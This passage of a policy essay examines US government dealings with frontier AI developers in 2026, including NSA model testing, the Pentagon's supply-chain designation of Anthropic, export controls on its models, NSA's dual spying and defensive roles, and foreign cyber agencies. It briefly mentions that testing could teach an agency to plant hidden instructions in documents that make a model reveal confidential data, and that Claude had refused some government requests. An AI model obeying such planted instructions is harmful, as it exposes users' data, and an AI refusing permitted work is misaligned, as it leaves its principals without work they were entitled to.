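Trump took the opposite approach in his executive order. Section 3 gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent institute, and doesn't mention CAISI by name. Spy agencies and Commerce were already at odds in May over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

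CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also become a weaker alternative since then. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, and it has no permanent head. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research. In his office's June *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd asked about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results.

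Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more money and influence, but critics worry that political officials might change or suppress its findings. So civilian status doesn't guarantee independence, and the center is too small to replace NSA's testing quickly. A larger budget and permission to publish could solve much of the problem, but similar changes at NSA would still leave it an intelligence agency.

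In April, CISA didn't have Mythos Preview, though NSA and the Commerce center did, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

### The government as customer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a sale. In fall 2025 the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

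On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives and gave them three days to agree, according to the California court. He said that if they didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth formally designated the company a risk on 3 March.

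Hegseth used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts:

- **27 August, California:** The district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. It also found that the company wasn't a supply chain risk as title 10 of the US Code defines one.
- **25 September, Washington:** The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that this law doesn't require malice, only a reasonable concern about security, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

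Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case in October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Unless Anthropic wins, government contractors that rely on its models face legal risk.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that a commander can't depend on a system that might refuse an order in battle, even if the supplier means no harm. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same case, and argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. But barring contractors from using Claude goes much further than this concern required. The department could have met it by buying from another supplier, as the California court said it was free to do.

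The government also kept dealing with the company it had called a threat. The California court noted that officials were still discussing sensitive work involving Mythos in August. Seventeen former national security officials cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

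For security partnerships, the most worrying part of the appeals ruling may be the evidence the judges accepted. They cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed the problem, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Good defensive assistance requires companies to be open with agencies about their faults, but if a fault that a company has fixed can help justify a ban, its lawyers may advise it to show agencies as few as possible.

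Trump made a similar threat in section 3(b) of NSPM-11, three days after the executive order. It requires agencies to end contracts involving a company that repeatedly acts against certain policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. One of those policies, according to the White House text, is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the government's missions depend on, or prevent the government from using it.

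Breaking Defense read this as an order to drop any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The text is somewhat narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct and concerns the ability to stop the government using a system. A limit written only into a contract might not count. But agency heads will make the first decision on that, and few companies will want to risk losing a contract to test it.

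The one-year exceptions to section 3(b) can also cover testing, so they might allow NSA's use of Mythos. But a company in dispute with the government might need a new exception every year to keep its security partnership.

### The government as regulator

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, reportedly by letter, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The public may have lost access because Anthropic found it impractical to check every user's nationality.

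The letter does not appear to be public, so its exact terms and legal reasoning are uncertain. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards, not a formal government test.

Export law is also an awkward basis for restricting a chatbot. The government can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Commerce Department has said potential access isn't enough. A model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. A Biden administration rule would have controlled exports of model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

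Even parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the restrictions, which the administration later lifted. A government with several powers over a company can therefore accidentally interfere with its own security work.

OpenAI faced gentler pressure two weeks later. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

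### Partnership or license?

The same events support two different accounts. In the first, developers and the government are partners. The companies need intelligence about attackers, the government needs to know what new models can do, and both want critical systems fixed before criminals get the same tools. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that Victoria Espinel, who leads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's voluntary approach. The companies also continue to cooperate in other ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year.

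Supporters of this view can also cite Just Security's argument that a compulsory permit system without a basis in statute would quickly fail in court. Even under pressure, OpenAI waited only 12 days between its limited release and the reported approval of a broad one.

In the second account, the government has created a licensing system without asking Congress. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. A developer that watched the government pull Anthropic's models from the market can guess that the same might happen to its own models if it refuses a request.

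Suppose, to use invented figures, that a month of testing would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales, while refusing would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a restriction that would cost it $3 billion. Refusing has an expected cost of $300 million, so the company will agree to the test although nobody has ordered it to. A threat doesn't have to be explicit, or even very likely to be carried out, to change the decision.

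The strongest evidence of real consent is that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted government testing in 2024, well before the pressure of 2026. However, they accepted it from a civilian center, which does not show that they would have chosen NSA to test their models.

The evidence for licensing also has a weakness, because the Anthropic restrictions and the GPT-5.6 request both came before the framework was finished and so don't show how it works. A better test would be a developer that refused access, released a covered model anyway and suffered no consequences. There appears to be no public example of this, or of the government punishing a company for refusing a test under the framework.

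Developers probably want some of what the government offers, but they can't be confident that refusing is safe. This matters for defensive assistance because a company that feels forced to cooperate may do only the minimum. It may give NSA a model to test without telling the agency about suspicious logins on its own network.

### Foreign customers

Foreign customers can lose access to a model because of these negotiations, in which they have no part. The June restrictions showed that a business outside the United States could lose access to an American model it had built a product on, with almost no warning. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connected American control over releases to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without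 depending on decisions made elsewhere.

NSA's involvement may add to this distrust. Access to a model doesn't by itself give the agency the messages that customers send to it, and NSA would need a separate legal basis, such as Section 702, to collect them. But testing could teach NSA how to trick the model, for example with hidden instructions in a document that make it reveal confidential data. If NSA kept such a trick secret, it could use it against foreign companies that rely on the model. A developer can't easily reassure those companies while the limits on how NSA may use its access remain secret.

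Conner wrote that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. An allied government that could test an American model itself might be more willing to trust it, and could then reassure its own companies.

Open-weight models avoid part of the problem. A customer that has downloaded one can keep running it after a dispute in Washington. The testing program also excludes these models, so it gives NSA no head start on them. Customers who distrust NSA may prefer open-weight models even if they are less capable, though anyone, including NSA, can download one and study it for weaknesses.

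There appear to be no public figures on how many foreign customers have left American developers for these reasons. Many may stay because the models are better or because they trust Chinese suppliers less. But even the American military now seems to see a risk in relying on one supplier. Cyber Command is building systems that let it switch between models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that operators might want to use an open-source model made in China.

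## One agency or two: the American record

For most of its history, NSA has both spied on foreign communications and protected American ones. The agency's leaders have repeatedly changed how closely its spies and defensive staff work together, but no president has moved the defensive staff into a separate agency. The record is therefore better evidence of the problems of combining the two jobs than of how well separating them would work.

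Some people who say they want to "split NSA" mean separating the defensive staff from the spies. Others mean ending the dual-hat, the practice of having one officer lead both NSA and Cyber Command. Ending the dual-hat alone would leave the spies and the defensive staff under the same director, so it would do little to reassure AI developers that worry about what NSA might do with their logs.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

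Encryption keys are made from random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can read the messages without breaking the cipher. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from NSA, and most cryptographers now believe that NSA built a back door into it.

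The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to work out the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply P by s. The first coordinate of the result becomes the new s.
2. Multiply Q by the new s, take the first coordinate, drop 16 bits and output the rest.

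Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can take one output and try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to list the candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They didn't claim that NSA knew d, but NSA had never explained how it chose Q. Emails NIST later released show that in 2004 a contractor told a NIST cryptographer that NSA had rejected another way of generating Q, and that he himself wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly.

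In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a program of about $250 million a year to make commercial products easier to spy on, partly by influencing encryption standards. The Times also reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. The case against NSA is strong but not proven, because the agency has never admitted to a back door and nobody has published d, the secret number needed to use one.

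The weakness also helped other attackers. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own value of Q. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) describes how intruders changed that value in Juniper's code in 2012. Whoever chose the new value could probably decrypt customers' private connections. Juniper did not announce the problem until December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's investigation blamed a Chinese group.

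The episode damaged trust in NSA's later work. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from several allied countries had resisted NSA's proposal to make two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, international standards, and that some cited the Snowden documents. The international standards body dropped the proposal the next year. Nobody had shown that either cipher had a back door, so distrust of NSA may have deprived the public of good security tools.

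Dual_EC_DRBG is the best evidence that an agency with both jobs may misuse its role as an adviser. It is much weaker evidence for the usual remedy of giving the jobs to separate agencies, because NIST was already a separate civilian agency and published the generator anyway. It relied on NSA's cryptographers and had too few of its own. In 2014 an outside panel advised NIST to hire more, so that it could assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. A separate defensive agency for AI would need that ability too, or it might pass on NSA's advice under a more trusted name.

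### The Review Group and its critics

After the Snowden leaks, Barack Obama appointed the five-member President's Review Group to examine American surveillance. Its members included Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Richard Clarke, who had advised three presidents on security, so the group understood what spy agencies need. Its December 2013 report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended limiting NSA to collecting foreign intelligence and making its defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency inside the Department of Defense. It also recommended that different people lead NSA and Cyber Command.

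The group gave several reasons for moving the defensive staff:

- Defenders want to fix weaknesses that spies may want to exploit.
- A successful spying operation produces intelligence that senior managers notice, while good defense produces few dramatic successes.
- Companies and academics own or study most of the systems that need protection, and they would cooperate more readily with an agency that doesn't spy.

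These remain the main arguments for separation. But the group's proposal would have left both agencies under the secretary of defense, who could still have settled disputes in favor of spying. It would mainly have moved those disputes to a higher level and given the defensive agency its own budget and leader.

A few days before it published the report, the White House announced that it would keep the dual-hat. It also left the Information Assurance Directorate where it was.

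### Merging in 2016, partly unmerging in 2019

In 2016 the next NSA Director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead began a reorganization called NSA21, which merged the defensive and signals intelligence directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. He complained that NSA had built "walls of granite" between the two. He thought people who studied how to break into a system should work beside people who protected similar ones.

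Current and former officials consider the NSA21 reorganization a failure that created more bureaucratic confusion, Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. It was supposed to take two years, but a former official quoted in Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* said it was still unfinished in 2026. These are anonymous opinions about the whole reorganization, which changed many things besides merging the two jobs. They don't show that the merger caused the trouble, or that AI companies or anyone else got worse protection.

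In October 2019 General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, opened a new Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger. The agency's defensive work again had its own leader and public representative, but Nakasone didn't restore its old separation from intelligence work. He wanted the directorate to use foreign intelligence to protect military systems and the companies that supply them.

Three months later, NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates. An attacker could have used it to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company. For the first time, NSA let Microsoft credit it publicly for finding a flaw. This was a useful gesture, but one disclosure can't show whether the new directorate changed how often NSA kept flaws secret, and NSA had disclosed many flaws before 2019.

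### The dual-hat

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, and it began work the next year at Fort Meade, NSA's headquarters. It started with NSA staff, equipment and other resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Having the NSA Director lead the new command made these resources easier to share. This arrangement was meant to be temporary, MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* notes, but it has lasted ever since. *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (Di Pane, 2019) said that many people thought a split was inevitable.

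In 2016 Congress made a split harder. Before ending the dual-hat, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must jointly certify that this won't create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. They must also certify that the organizations have:

- enough computer infrastructure to meet the needs of each;
- systems for planning and commanding cyber operations, and for keeping them from interfering with each other;
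- tools and weapons that can achieve the required effects;
- ways to collect intelligence and prepare for operations;
- facilities for training staff and for testing and rehearsing operations;
- a cyber force that is ready for its missions.

These conditions are sensible for a military command that developed while relying on NSA. But none of them covers whether companies trust NSA or whether its defensive work gets enough attention, so the two officials could satisfy every condition without considering AI developers' interests.

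Obama objected to Congress setting such conditions, and he supported separate leaders. Trump tried to end the dual-hat arrangement in the last weeks of his first term and failed. A review under Joe Biden found "substantial benefits" in keeping it, according to Nakasone, who was then leading both organizations. Trump's advisers returned to the idea of ending it before his second term, but The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* reported that officials had quietly abandoned the idea by 2025. The officials thought dissolving the arrangement could take three years and reassembling the organizations another three, and it might take longer, given what happened to NSA21.

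Congress added further protection in the 2026 defense act, which prohibits the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the responsibilities of Cyber Command's leader (The Record, *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*).

General Joshua Rudd became head of both the NSA and Cyber Command in March 2026, after the Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29 (The Record, *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*). He had promised senators that he would assess the dual-hat arrangement objectively, though he already called it very effective (DefenseScoop, *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat*, 2026). In April he told the Senate that the arrangement let him make decisions "at the speed of war" (Rudd, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026).

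The question may come up again in a debate about military staffing. Cyber Command depends on the Army, Navy and other services to supply its people, and some members of Congress want a separate cyber service instead. A Senate committee rejected one such proposal in June, according to *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues* (Novelly, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) calls the question of a separate service inseparable in practice from the future of the dual-hat. If Cyber Command had its own service, it would presumably need fewer of NSA's people.

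### The case for joining

**Attackers and defenders need the same expertise.** The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, is good evidence of this. NSA helped IBM strengthen the cipher's internal tables. In 1990 academics published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking such ciphers, and the standard resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the method since 1974 and kept it secret at NSA's request.

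NSA's expertise improved the cipher, but the agency also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, according to an internal history that it later declassified. It probably did so because of its interest in spying. The two settled on 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so a 56-bit key was 2⁸ = 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found a key in less than three days.

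Experts could move between two agencies or work together on particular problems, so the need for shared expertise doesn't prove that they must have the same employer. A shortage of experts is a better argument for one agency, because two agencies would have to compete for the same small group of people. Nakasone has said that 13.5 percent of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

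**Spying on attackers produces better warnings.** In 2008 NSA analysts found malicious software sending signals from a classified military network. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that NSA's hackers then looked abroad for new versions of it, which let defenders prepare before those versions reached military computers. The defenders couldn't have got this warning by watching their own network.

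The military owned that network, though, so NSA didn't have to persuade a private company to cooperate. NSA's foreign spying also failed to expose in time the largest known Russian intrusion of the next 15 years. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and used it to enter nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign while investigating a breach of its own network. Legal limits on what NSA can watch inside the United States partly explain the failure, but an AI developer still can't rely on NSA to notice every serious attack.

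Neither case shows how much worse a warning would have been if one agency had passed it to another. Either way, NSA would have to decide whether to risk exposing the source.

**One organization is faster.** Rudd says that without unified leadership, intelligence priorities and cyber operations could diverge and responses could slow (IANS, *NSA nominee urges speed, integration in US cyber defence*). His predecessor, Lieutenant General William Hartman, said much the same. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, also thinks the two organizations do better together than alone.

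Rudd and Hartman know the work, but they were also defending their own authority, and the government has published no figures on how much time the dual-hat saves. Cyber Command has never had a leader who wasn't also running NSA, so the Biden review could interview people about splitting the two jobs but couldn't observe the results.

Speed matters more than it did. Nakasone, citing CrowdStrike, said that an intruder took hours to move from the first computer to others in 2018, and an average of 29 minutes in 2025. That is too little time for a general or committee to direct a response, so a developer would have to respond itself. Planning an operation to disrupt an attacker and deciding whether to send a warning both take longer. The dual-hat arrangement can save the military time on the first, and perhaps NSA time on the second.

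When NSA wants to keep reading a server that Cyber Command wants to disable, one commander in charge of both can weigh the two interests and decide. Two commanders might each overvalue their own job, and a superior would have to choose between them.

A 2008 dispute shows the limits of the "dual-hat" arrangement, in which the NSA Director also leads the military's cyber unit. The Pentagon wanted to take down an extremist web forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to watch militants. The NSA Director led the military unit responsible, a forerunner of Cyber Command. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the unit dismantled the forum over the CIA's objections and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. A dual-hatted director can settle a dispute between NSA and the military, but not one with the CIA, the FBI or the company whose model is at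 risk.

### The case for separating

The best-supported premise is that the two jobs create a conflict of interest. The NSA had reasons to weaken encryption that it was supposed to help strengthen, and for years it kept secret the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

The known cases can't show how often this happens, because the public learns of NSA's worst decisions through leaks and rarely hears about the flaws the agency helps to fix. They also don't show that separating defense from offense would remove the conflict. A separate defensive agency could still be outvoted in the equities process, though it could at least argue its own case there.

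**Offensive work gets priority in budgets and disputes.** In 2017, senior intelligence officials told Reuters that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offensive work, including spying. More recently, Prensa Libre cited a former official as saying that Tailored Access Operations, an elite hacking unit that Rudd has revived, would receive a significant budget increase in the year starting in October 2026.

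This is suggestive, but it's unclear what share defense should get, since spying on well-protected foreign targets may cost more than writing advice and testing networks. NSA's budget is also secret, so outsiders can't see how the agency splits its money. Defense can lose out to spying when the two share a budget, but a separate agency isn't guaranteed better treatment, and its budget is easier to cut. CISA has no spies to compete with, yet the Trump administration cut it deeply.

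**Some people distrust an agency that spies, but many companies still cooperate.** The rejection of Simon and Speck shows that people can distrust NSA enough to refuse its help even when they have found nothing wrong with what it offers. But more than a hundred companies voluntarily share information with Cyber Command through its UNDERADVISEMENT program. Rudd told the Senate that the sharing is meant to help companies defend themselves and to help the command act against attackers, and the companies joined knowing both purposes. OpenAI also put Nakasone on its board in 2024.

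But the number of members shows only that some companies will share something. It doesn't count the companies that didn't join or measure what members withheld. A better test would compare what the same companies tell Cyber Command, NSA and CISA about the same attacks, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Foreign companies and customers probably trust NSA less than American military suppliers do, which matters because AI developers sell to all of them.

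**Critics say one leader has too much power.** The officer who commands Cyber Command also runs NSA, generally considered the largest American spy agency. Since June 2026, the same officer has also had the power to decide which American AI models are dangerous enough for special treatment. The Record reported that critics also say the two posts are too much work for one person, and that some don't want a military officer running NSA.

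When one person leads both organizations, a single firing can disrupt both. In April 2025, Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who led NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, and both went without a confirmed leader for almost a year. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, claimed credit for the dismissal. Separate leaders might have limited the damage to one organization. But Trump removed Haugh's civilian deputy at NSA at the same time, so a president who distrusted two separate leaders could presumably have fired both. Separation makes it harder for one official to abuse these powers, but it does little to restrain the president.

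### Separate units under one head

One compromise is to keep both jobs at NSA but give each its own staff and leader. A developer could then deal with people whose careers depend on good defense, and NSA could still warn it without going through another agency. Nakasone's 2019 directorate was close to this arrangement.

But NSA had such an arrangement long before 2019. The Information Assurance Directorate was a separate unit when NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG and during most of the years when it kept EternalBlue secret. The separation didn't prevent these mistakes, though it may have prevented others that never became public. When the two staffs disagree, they still answer to the same director, whose main customers want intelligence. Public documents don't make clear whether the defensive staff knew about the Dual_EC_DRBG back door.

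The arrangement also depends on each director's preferences. Rogers merged the directorates without needing a new law, Nakasone partly undid that three years later, and Rudd is now changing the structure again. In September 2026 he told staff that he would create five mission centers, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, which are supposed to be fully working by January. Matishak reported that the centers will replace the existing directorates, while Prensa Libre said it was unclear whether they would replace them or be added above them.

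NSA's reorganization might help its defensive side. A former official said the head of each center will have roughly the powers of a deputy director, which could give the cybersecurity chief more influence relative to the agency's spies. Nakasone told a conference in October that a reorganization was probably necessary, but that much depended on how NSA carried it out.

Thomas Drake, a former NSA executive who exposed waste and warrantless surveillance there, is more doubtful. In Between The Lines' *Trump NSA Restructuring Plan is a Poor Substitute for Meaningful Reform*, he says the plan leaves open who controls decisions, money, people and data. His complaint fits the public accounts, including Matishak's, whose sources said in September that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the unit that helps AI developers.

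Suppose a developer reports that a Chinese company is copying its model through thousands of false accounts. The AI center could claim the case because it involves AI, and the cybersecurity center could claim it because the developer needs help. The China center could claim it because the attacker is Chinese, and the global intelligence center because its hackers might enter the attacker's network. If the cybersecurity chief wanted to close the accounts and the China chief wanted to watch them, Rudd would have to decide, and he would also be responsible for any military operation against the company.

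## How other countries divide the work

Germany separated its defensive staff from its spies in 1991, which no American president has done with NSA. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, and became a civilian agency under the interior ministry. France also has a civilian defensive agency, ANSSI. Britain, Australia and Canada each keep defense and spying together in their signals intelligence agency.

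| Country | Defensive body | Who operates abroad | Who approves operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ | GCHQ and the National Cyber Force | Ministers, plus a judge for some hacking |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | ASD, which also supports the military | Defence minister |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | CSE, with the military | Defence minister, with a role for the foreign minister |
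| France | ANSSI, under the prime minister | The foreign intelligence service (DGSE) and the military's cyber command | President and prime minister |
| Germany | BSI, under the interior ministry | BND for spying; the armed forces | A council of judges for BND hacking; parliament for military deployments |

These countries are an imperfect test of the two designs. No known study isolates the effect of agency structure on how well a country protects its companies, and the agencies count incidents differently. Britain, Australia and Canada also share intelligence with NSA through the Five Eyes alliance, so a good Canadian warning may be due more to NSA's spying than to which agency houses Canada's defenders.

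Agencies outside the United States and China have little experience with frontier developers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a few firms in those two countries produce the most capable models. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are much smaller than the American leaders.

### How separate the civilian agencies are

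A developer in Germany or France can ask for help from an agency that does no spying itself, the BSI or ANSSI, but intelligence services may still see what the developer reports. German law lets the BSI support the police and the intelligence services against activities that target or exploit computer systems, though the BSI must record their requests. In France, ANSSI works with the intelligence services and the military's cyber command in a standing center for cyber crises. Both countries evidently decided that defenders need regular contact with people who watch the attackers.

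Both civilian agencies also regulate companies. Since December 2025, when Germany put a European cybersecurity directive into law, the BSI has supervised roughly 29,500 companies. A German company that tells the BSI about a break-in may therefore be telling its regulator. The spy agencies GCHQ and ASD don't regulate ordinary companies' security in a comparable way, so a developer might find them easier to talk to in this respect.

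### Who may act abroad

Canada has the clearest public rules. The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) requires the defence minister to personally sign a separate authorization for each kind of activity, and each kind has its own second check. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives the numbers for April 2025 to March 2026.

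| Activity | Section | Second check | Authorizations in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | 26 | Intelligence Commissioner, an independent former judge | 3 |
| Protecting a federal network | 27(1) | Intelligence Commissioner | 1 |
| Protecting a designated non-federal network | 27(2) | Intelligence Commissioner, after the owner or operator asks in writing | 5 |
| Defensive cyber operations | 29 | Consultation with the foreign minister | 1 |
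| Active cyber operations | 30 | Request or consent of the foreign minister | 3 |

Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) can conduct defensive operations to protect particular Canadian systems, and active operations to disrupt foreign groups for broader security or foreign policy reasons. An authorization lasts up to a year and can cover several operations, so we can't tell from the four cyber operation authorizations how many operations CSE carried out. CSE did report acting against ten ransomware groups.

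Under section 34(4), a team with permission to disable a server may not collect information from it unless an intelligence or cybersecurity authorization also allows that. If CSE attacked a thief's server to protect a developer, it would need a second authorization to collect information there, and two sets of reviewers would then have looked at its reasons.

CSE's report includes the best public example of one agency doing both jobs in sequence. In 2025, CSE's defensive staff spotted a phishing campaign against federal institutions and other designated systems. Its intelligence staff identified the attackers' tools, and CSE then disrupted their infrastructure. Supporters of combining the jobs hope for this kind of coordination. But CSE is describing its own success, and it didn't report how long each step took or how soon the attackers returned.

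Even where one agency has both jobs, some cases need a second agency and a judge. By law, CSE may not direct cyber operations at infrastructure in Canada, so it couldn't use those powers against a thief who stored stolen weights on a rented server in Montreal. The domestic intelligence service might be able to act instead. Schmitz (2026), in *Federal Court discloses first decision on cyber ‘threat reduction measures’*, reports that a court secretly gave the service a warrant in 2024 to act against foreign malware on Canadian devices, the first warrant of its kind.

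Britain's National Cyber Force, set up in 2020, carries out offensive cyber operations with staff from GCHQ, the military, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and a defence laboratory. Ministers approve its operations, largely under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. Hacking that requires a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also needs a judge's approval. The Force does not publish a count of its operations that could be compared with Canada's.

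In 2023 the Force said that it often tries to make opponents doubt their own information and technology instead of simply breaking things. That could be worth trying after model weights are stolen, since no agency can be sure of destroying every copy. A thief who suspects a file is fake or damaged has to stop and check it, but running the model on a few standard tests would settle most doubts within hours.

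Section 7 of Australia's Intelligence Services Act 2001 lets the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) disrupt cybercrime by people outside the country. But a company can't order such an operation. ASD states in its guidance for lawyers that offensive cyber activity in support of organizations' security is outside its remit. A victim may still benefit when ASD attacks a foreign gang for national purposes.

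Although France separates defensive and offensive cyber work, Article L.2321-2 of its defence code lets state services enter the systems behind an attack to understand it and neutralize its effects. They must follow conditions set by the prime minister, and the attack must threaten the country's military or economic potential, its security or its ability to survive. The theft of a leading French AI model might qualify, but the theft of a minor one probably wouldn't.

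Germany has been more restrictive. The BND may hack foreigners abroad to collect intelligence, but the government has long disputed who, if anyone, may disable an attacker's server. The constitution leaves most policing of threats to the 16 states, so it is difficult to create a federal power. The coalition that took office in May 2025 promised to expand active cyber defense within constitutional limits, and Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt has since pushed for federal powers to disrupt servers abroad. It is unclear how far those proposals had got by late 2026. If Germany gives such powers to the BSI itself, it will partly undo the separation it made in 1991.

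### How a company gets help

Most requests for help don't have to go through a minister. A British company can contact the NCSC directly, and ASD offers victims free technical help. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. ANSSI confirmed 1,361 incidents in 2024, and ASD responded to more than 1,200 in the year to June 2025. These totals aren't comparable, because each agency has its own threshold for what to count.

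Canada's Cyber Centre responded to 1,688 incidents at Canadian organizations outside the federal government in 2025–26. It identified 1,188 of them itself, about 70 percent, and learned of the other 500 from reports. Waiting for a company to notice an intruder is slower. But CSE, the Cyber Centre's parent agency, doesn't separate the incidents it found through foreign spying from those it found by other means, such as scanning the internet for weak systems, much of which a civilian agency could also do.

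CSE needs an authorization when it wants deeper access, for example to install sensors that collect a company's traffic. The Intelligence Commissioner's *Reasons of Decision* on a case from 2024 set out the process:

1. The owner or operator of the network asks CSE in writing to protect it.
2. The network must be one that the minister has designated as important to the government. An order from 2020 covers bodies in sectors such as health, energy and telecommunications.
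3. The chief of CSE applies to the minister and explains why the work is necessary.
4. The minister decides whether the work is reasonable and proportionate, and whether CSE needs the information it will collect.
5. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasoning. CSE can start only if he approves.

In that case the commissioner approved the work first and wrote his reasons later, so CSE wouldn't have to wait. In an emergency, the minister can authorize work for up to five days without the commissioner's approval. CSE can then apply orally, but the company's request must still be in writing.

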